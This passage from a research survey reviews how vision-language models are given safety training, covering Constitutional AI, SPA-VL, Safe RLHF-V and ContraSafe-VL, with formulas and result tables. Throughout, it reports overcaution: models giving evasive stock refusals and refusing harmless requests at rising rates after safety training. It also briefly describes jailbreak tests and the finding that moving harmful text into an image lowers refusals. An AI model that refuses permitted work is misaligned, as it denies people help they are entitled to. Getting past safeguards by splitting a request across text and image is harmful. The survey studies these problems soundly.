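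The critic and writer don't always improve each other. During training of the 4-billion-parameter models, the critic's revised choices were less accurate than its first ones, because discussion with the writer sometimes changed a correct judgement to a wrong one. At 8 billion parameters, both copies became better judges in a version where the writer answered without seeing the discussion or the preferred answer, but the answers scored lower (74.7 instead of 76.4).

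## Safety preferences: from Constitutional AI to ContraSafe-VL

A model can earn a high safety score by refusing too often, as Zou and colleagues suspected of their GRPO model. Anthropic had run into the same problem with text by 2022. Its assistant often answered sensitive questions with stock replies such as "I can't answer that", because the crowdworkers who compared its answers had rewarded evasive ones. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced the crowdworkers' judgments of harm with those of a model guided by written principles.

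### Principles in place of human labels

Constitutional AI starts with a model trained to be helpful but not harmless, and a list of 16 principles. The process has five steps:

1. The model answers a prompt meant to elicit something harmful.
2. It criticises its own answer according to a randomly drawn principle and rewrites it, four times in a row.
3. A pretrained model learns to imitate the rewritten answers, along with helpful answers to ordinary prompts.
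4. This new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model picks the less harmful one according to a principle.
5. These choices, mixed with human comparisons about helpfulness, train a reward model for reinforcement learning.

In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi. The model first recommends an app, then criticises this as an invasion of privacy, and finally advises against the idea.

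The judge in step 4 gives a probability, not just a choice. If it assigns 0.6 to answer A and 0.2 to answer B, the training target is

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(A)+P(B)} = \frac{0.6}{0.6+0.2} = 0.75 ,$$

so the reward model learns that A is probably better, not certainly. When the judge reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues limited them to between 40% and 60%, because the tuned model otherwise gave more extreme answers.

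The data included 182,831 comparisons about harm, all judged by a model, and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. At a given level of helpfulness, crowdworkers found the resulting 52-billion-parameter model less harmful than models trained on human labels. It also hardly ever gave evasive answers.

This comparison somewhat favours the new method because Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, while the workers who produced the older human labels had no such instruction. The written critiques were often inaccurate, and large models did about as well when they rewrote their answers without them. With too much training, the model became harsh or added stock reassurances to its answers.

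### Requests that depend on the image

The instruction to choose the less harmful answer works just as well for a question about a photo, but the judge may need both the text and the image to understand the request. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V rated answers for ethical considerations with access to the image, but most of the prompts weren't about safety.

A question about planning an event is harmless by itself, but not if it comes with a photo of a riot. A question about which attachments to use to "shoot" a group of people from far away is about photography if the picture shows camera lenses, and about violence if it shows rifle parts. A model can also make the opposite error and treat a disturbing picture as proof of bad intent, for example by refusing to help with an article that condemns domestic violence.

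Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025), in *DUAL-Bench*, found that models often either refuse outright or give dangerous help. They argue that a model should instead complete the harmless part of a request and warn about the rest.

### SPA-VL: one judgement for safety and helpfulness

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) built *SPA-VL*, a safety dataset of 100,788 preference pairs, without human labelling. They searched a large web collection for images related to 53 types of harm. Google's Gemini wrote three prompts for each image, and 12 models supplied the answers. For each prompt, they took two answers from models with different safety ratings. GPT-4V judged each pair in both orders and picked the better answer for harmlessness and helpfulness together.

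GPT-4V agreed with people on 94% to 98% of a sample of these pairs, versus 76% on VLFeedback, probably in part because answers from a safe and an unsafe model are easier to rank. A safety classifier still flagged 11.7% of the chosen answers as unsafe, compared with 42.2% of the rejected ones. The chosen answers were also about 20% longer on average, so training on these pairs could favor length as well as safety.

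DPO on 30,000 of the pairs cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of harmful answers on MM-SafetyBench, a test with harmful questions and images, from 20.5% to 0.6%. Tripling the data didn't lower it further. As the amount of training data grew, GPT-4 rated the model's answers to ordinary requests as more helpful.

The contrast between good and bad answers seems to have mattered. After Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA on about 10,000 pairs of answers from the three safest models, it gave harmful answers to 65% of requests in a text-only attack test. The rate was 61% when the pairs came from the five least safe models, and 7% when they came from all 12. This is consistent with delta learning, since a pair of safe answers teaches a model little about what to avoid.

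Helpfulness ratings don't show how often a model refuses safe requests. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, measured this after training another model, Tulu-2-VL, on SPA-VL with DPO. On XSTest, a set of harmless text questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process, refusals rose from 14.4% to 42.0%. The model's accuracy also fell from 63.2% to 50.2% on MME, but changed by no more than a point on two other general tests.

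Newer models and other training methods can have the same problem. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites results by Rong and colleagues for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on MOSSBench, a set of safe requests with images that may look alarming. The model refused 21% of them before safety training, 64% after fine-tuning on one safety dataset and 95% after fine-tuning on another.

### Safe RLHF-V: separate labels

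A model can't learn from a single preference label whether an answer won because it was safe or because it was useful. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore labels safety and usefulness separately. Its dataset, BeaverTails-V, has about 32,000 prompts, which a model wrote for images from web searches in 20 categories of harm. Several models answered the prompts, and the researchers paired answers that differed in meaning.

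GPT-4o seems to have judged the pairs, despite the "human feedback" in the paper's full title, since Ji and colleagues justify their labelling by citing GPT-4o's agreement with people. Safety scores range from −3 to 3. A bare refusal gets 0 or 1, and a refusal that explains the danger gets 2 or 3, which discourages the evasiveness that Anthropic had found.

The helpfulness labels train a reward model $R$. The safety labels train a cost model $C$, which gives harmful answers positive numbers. Reinforcement learning then looks for the most helpful answers within a safety limit:

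$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\,[R(y,x)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(y,x) \le 0$$

In practice, the model maximises $R - \lambda C$, and the weight $\lambda$ changes during training. Suppose a harmful answer has a reward of 4 and a cost of 2, and a refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −1. With $\lambda = 1$, the harmful answer scores 2 and the refusal 1, but raising $\lambda$ to 2 changes the scores to 0 and 2, so the model favours the refusal. The weight rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls when the cost is below it. Ji and colleagues had to cap the weight because training could otherwise collapse. A fixed weight worked well only if they happened to choose a good value.

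Safety was harder to learn from few examples. With 5,000 pairs, the reward model ranked 82.2% of new pairs correctly and the cost model only 54.5%. With 30,000 pairs, the figures were 86.3% and 80.4%.

LLaVA-1.5-7B's new answers beat its original answers in about 68% of safety comparisons and 75% of helpfulness comparisons, averaged over five tests. Other methods did better on one measure alone. On BeaverTails-V's own test, reinforcement learning on just the safety labels won 95.7% of the safety comparisons, the combined method won 57.9%, and DPO on just the helpfulness labels won 23.5%. GPT-4o judged these comparisons too, so some of the gains may reflect its own preferences.

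A model can score higher on helpfulness without refusing fewer safe requests. Ji and colleagues provide more direct evidence about excessive caution with a separate filter they trained to flag harmful content. It wrongly flagged 47% of safe examples with only "safe" and "unsafe" labels, but 20% with labels for the severity of harm. Finer labels may help a model avoid this problem, although blocking 20% of safe content would still annoy users.

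### Images that barely change the request

Ji and colleagues argued that SPA-VL's images add little to its questions. Qwen2-VL-7B gave harmful answers to 4.0% of SPA-VL's questions without the images and 10.8% with them. For BeaverTails-V, the figure rose from 3.6% to 27.6%. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, however, the increase was nearly the same for both datasets (19 and 22 percentage points). An image can also make a model more likely to give a harmful answer without changing what the request means, so this test doesn't show how often the image is needed.

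*ContraSafe-VL* (Wu, Zhao et al., 2026) used a model to rate the requests themselves from 1 to 5, counting 3 or below as unsafe. SPA-VL's questions averaged 2.79 without images and 2.95 with them, while BeaverTails-V's averaged 1.96 and 2.17. Most of the danger in both datasets seems to be clear from the text, although the averages could hide images raising some scores and lowering others. A model trained on such data could learn to refuse requests that contain alarming words and ignore the image, much as mDPO's model learned to avoid hallucinations without images.

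### ContraSafe-VL: one question, two images

ContraSafe-VL, from October 2026, contains pairs of images that share a question but require different answers. Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model, writes the questions, guided by human-written examples. It keeps a question for an unsafe image only if the text alone seems harmless. It then writes instructions for changing the image, and an image editor carries them out.

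Some edits remove the dangerous part of an image, and others add something dangerous to a harmless image. If every edited image were safe, a model could learn to recognise traces of editing instead of danger. Three models then classify each combination of image and question as safe or unsafe. The researchers keep a pair only if the majority classification is safe for one combination and unsafe for the other.

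This produced 10,115 image pairs, or 20,230 queries. Adding 32,871 unpaired queries brings the total to 53,101, of which 46% are safe. The large share of safe queries should itself discourage excessive refusals.

Nine models answer each query. Qwen3.5-397B compares some of the answers for harmlessness and helpfulness, and its choices train a reward model for each. After rescaling the two scores to a common range, Wu and colleagues combine them:

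$$S = \lambda \hat{h} + (1-\lambda)\hat{u}$$

Here $\hat{h}$ is harmlessness, $\hat{u}$ is helpfulness, and $\lambda$ is 0.8 or 0.9 depending on the model being trained. With $\lambda = 0.8$, an answer that scores 1 for harmlessness and −1 for helpfulness gets 0.6, while one that scores 0 for harmlessness and 1 for helpfulness gets 0.2. Harmlessness counts for much more, but high helpfulness can still offset some harm, which the limit in Safe RLHF-V does not allow.

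The answer with the highest total score is chosen, and the rejected one is drawn at random from the other eight, as in Zephyr. The rejected answer may therefore be nearly as good as the chosen one, or better if the reward models misscored them. When both answers are sound refusals, DPO mostly trains the model to prefer one wording over another. SPA-VL's poor results with pairs from only safe models suggest that such pairs are of limited use. Wu and colleagues could have reduced their number by requiring a minimum difference in score.

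The image pairs add a separate training signal through an extra loss like mDPO's, which compares the two images. Refusing more often with both images doesn't lower this loss.

### What training on ContraSafe-VL achieved

Wu and colleagues first trained three models to imitate 20,000 of the chosen answers, then compared preference tuning on five datasets. The table shows the average percentage of safe answers across eight tests.

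| Training | Qwen2-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.5 | 80.8 | 92.0 |
| Imitation only | 87.1 | 89.0 | 90.5 |
| Then RLHF-V | 87.2 | 89.4 | 90.2 |
| Then MM-RLHF | 95.5 | 93.9 | 93.0 |
| Then SPA-VL | 93.8 | 94.6 | 95.3 |
| Then Safe RLHF-V | 93.7 | 96.1 | 94.8 |
| Then ContraSafe-VL | 96.9 | 96.9 | 96.4 |

ContraSafe-VL scored highest with every model, but only 0.8 to 1.4 points above the next best dataset. The grader, SingGuard-8B, was also one of the three models that voted on the dataset's labels, which may have given ContraSafe-VL a small advantage. But training on the rival datasets started from a model already trained on ContraSafe-VL's answers, so these scores don't show how well the rivals work alone.

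ContraSafe-VL's lead was larger on VLSBench, where the image matters because the text of the questions doesn't reveal the danger. Qwen2-VL scored 96.5% there with ContraSafe-VL and 92.4% with the best rival. But on a test of deliberate attacks, Qwen3-VL gave more safe answers with SPA-VL (84.3%) than with ContraSafe-VL (79.6%).

Wu and colleagues also report that models trained on their dataset refused fewer safe requests than those trained on the other datasets. For Qwen2-VL, the refusal rate was 4.1% after training on 1,000 examples, 8.9% with 20,000 and 6.3% with the full dataset. It fell by almost one percentage point between 50,000 and 53,101 examples, which suggests that differences of this size may be due to chance. Average scores on three tests of general ability changed little, falling by about 1 point for Qwen2-VL and rising by about 1 for InternVL3.5.

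The image pairs seem to have contributed to these results. When Wu and colleagues replaced the second image with a random crop, as in mDPO, Qwen2-VL had a worse balance between safety and unnecessary refusals, perhaps because a crop of a dangerous scene may well still be dangerous. This test is better evidence than their other one, which removed the image pairs and the extra loss together.

### Does safety training on text carry over?

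If safety training on text worked for images too, much of this effort would be unnecessary. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, argue that it can, because an image-text model turns every input into vectors for the same language model. They trained only that part of LLaVA, using text alone, with a method called unlearning:

$$\mathcal{L} = -0.5\,\ell_{\text{harm}} + \ell_{\text{refusal}} + \ell_{\text{normal}}$$

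The first two terms are based on the negative log-probabilities of a harmful answer and of a refusal to the same request. Lowering the total makes the harmful answer less likely and the refusal more likely, much as DPO would with a preference pair. The last term keeps answers to ordinary requests close to the original model's.

The table shows the percentage of harmful answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B. The last two columns are attack tests that use images.

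| Training | Text requests | Jailbreak in Pieces | miniJailBreakV |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2 | 75.7 | 37.5 |
| Unlearning with text | 6.0 | 7.5 | 1.8 |
| Unlearning with images, narrow dataset | 11.1 | 28.5 | 21.0 |
| Imitating refusals, same narrow dataset | 15.1 | 61.1 | 38.2 |
| Imitating refusals, varied image dataset | 9.8 | 7.9 | 6.8 |

Text training clearly helped against attacks with images. Chakraborty and colleagues go further and conclude that adding images to unlearning has no benefit, but they used a narrower dataset for the version with images. The varied image dataset worked far better than the narrow one for imitation, so variety could explain much of the difference.

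SPA-VL offers some support for their focus on the language model, although Zhang and colleagues trained that model with images. They got nearly the same results when they froze LLaVA's connector and trained only the language model, with 1.6% harmful answers on MM-SafetyBench compared with 0.6% when they trained both.

Lee and colleagues found much less transfer. They took Llama 2 Chat, which had already had safety training, and trained it to use images on LLaVA's data after removing unsafe examples. The model then gave harmful answers to 54.4% of text requests, up from 10.4%, and to 96.2% of requests with images. It also refused fewer harmless questions, 19.6% instead of 68.0%, so some of the lost caution had been excessive.

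They then compared DPO on text-only safety pairs with DPO on SPA-VL, both applied to Tulu-2-VL.

| Preference data | Harmful answers, text | Harmful answers, images | Refusals of safe text questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7 | 95.4 | 14.4 |
| Text-only safety pairs | 40.9 | 90.8 | 18.8 |
| SPA-VL | 19.5 | 14.0 | 42.0 |

The text pairs reduced harmful answers to text by more than a third but made little difference with images. SPA-VL helped with both. However, it also beat the text pairs on text, so it may have been the stronger safety dataset. It also led to many more unwanted refusals.

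The two studies used different models, tests and training methods, so they don't directly contradict each other. Their raw percentages also aren't comparable. Lee and colleagues found harmful answers to about 96% of requests on MM-SafetyBench before safety training, while Zhang and colleagues measured 21% for LLaVA-1.5. A gap that large probably reflects differences in grading or prompts as well as in the models.

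*Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024) attributes weak transfer to the image, which shifts the language model's internal representations away from those it learned to handle safely in text. Correcting the shift while the model answers restored much of its safety without new training, so the earlier safety training seems to survive but doesn't fully take effect with an image.

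*Text2VLM* (2025) later found a similar pattern. When part of each harmful text request was moved into an image, models refused less often, even when they understood the request. Open models often failed to understand the request at all, so it can be hard to tell poor reading from weak safety.

Safety behaviour can transfer incompletely even between two kinds of request about images. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* reports results for Qwen3-VL-8B on VLSU, a test of safety judgements that depend on image and text together. The model refused 78.0% of unsafe requests when it had to answer a question, but only 9.7% when it had to locate something in the picture. Fine-tuning on safety examples raised these rates to 92.9% and 96.5%, respectively.
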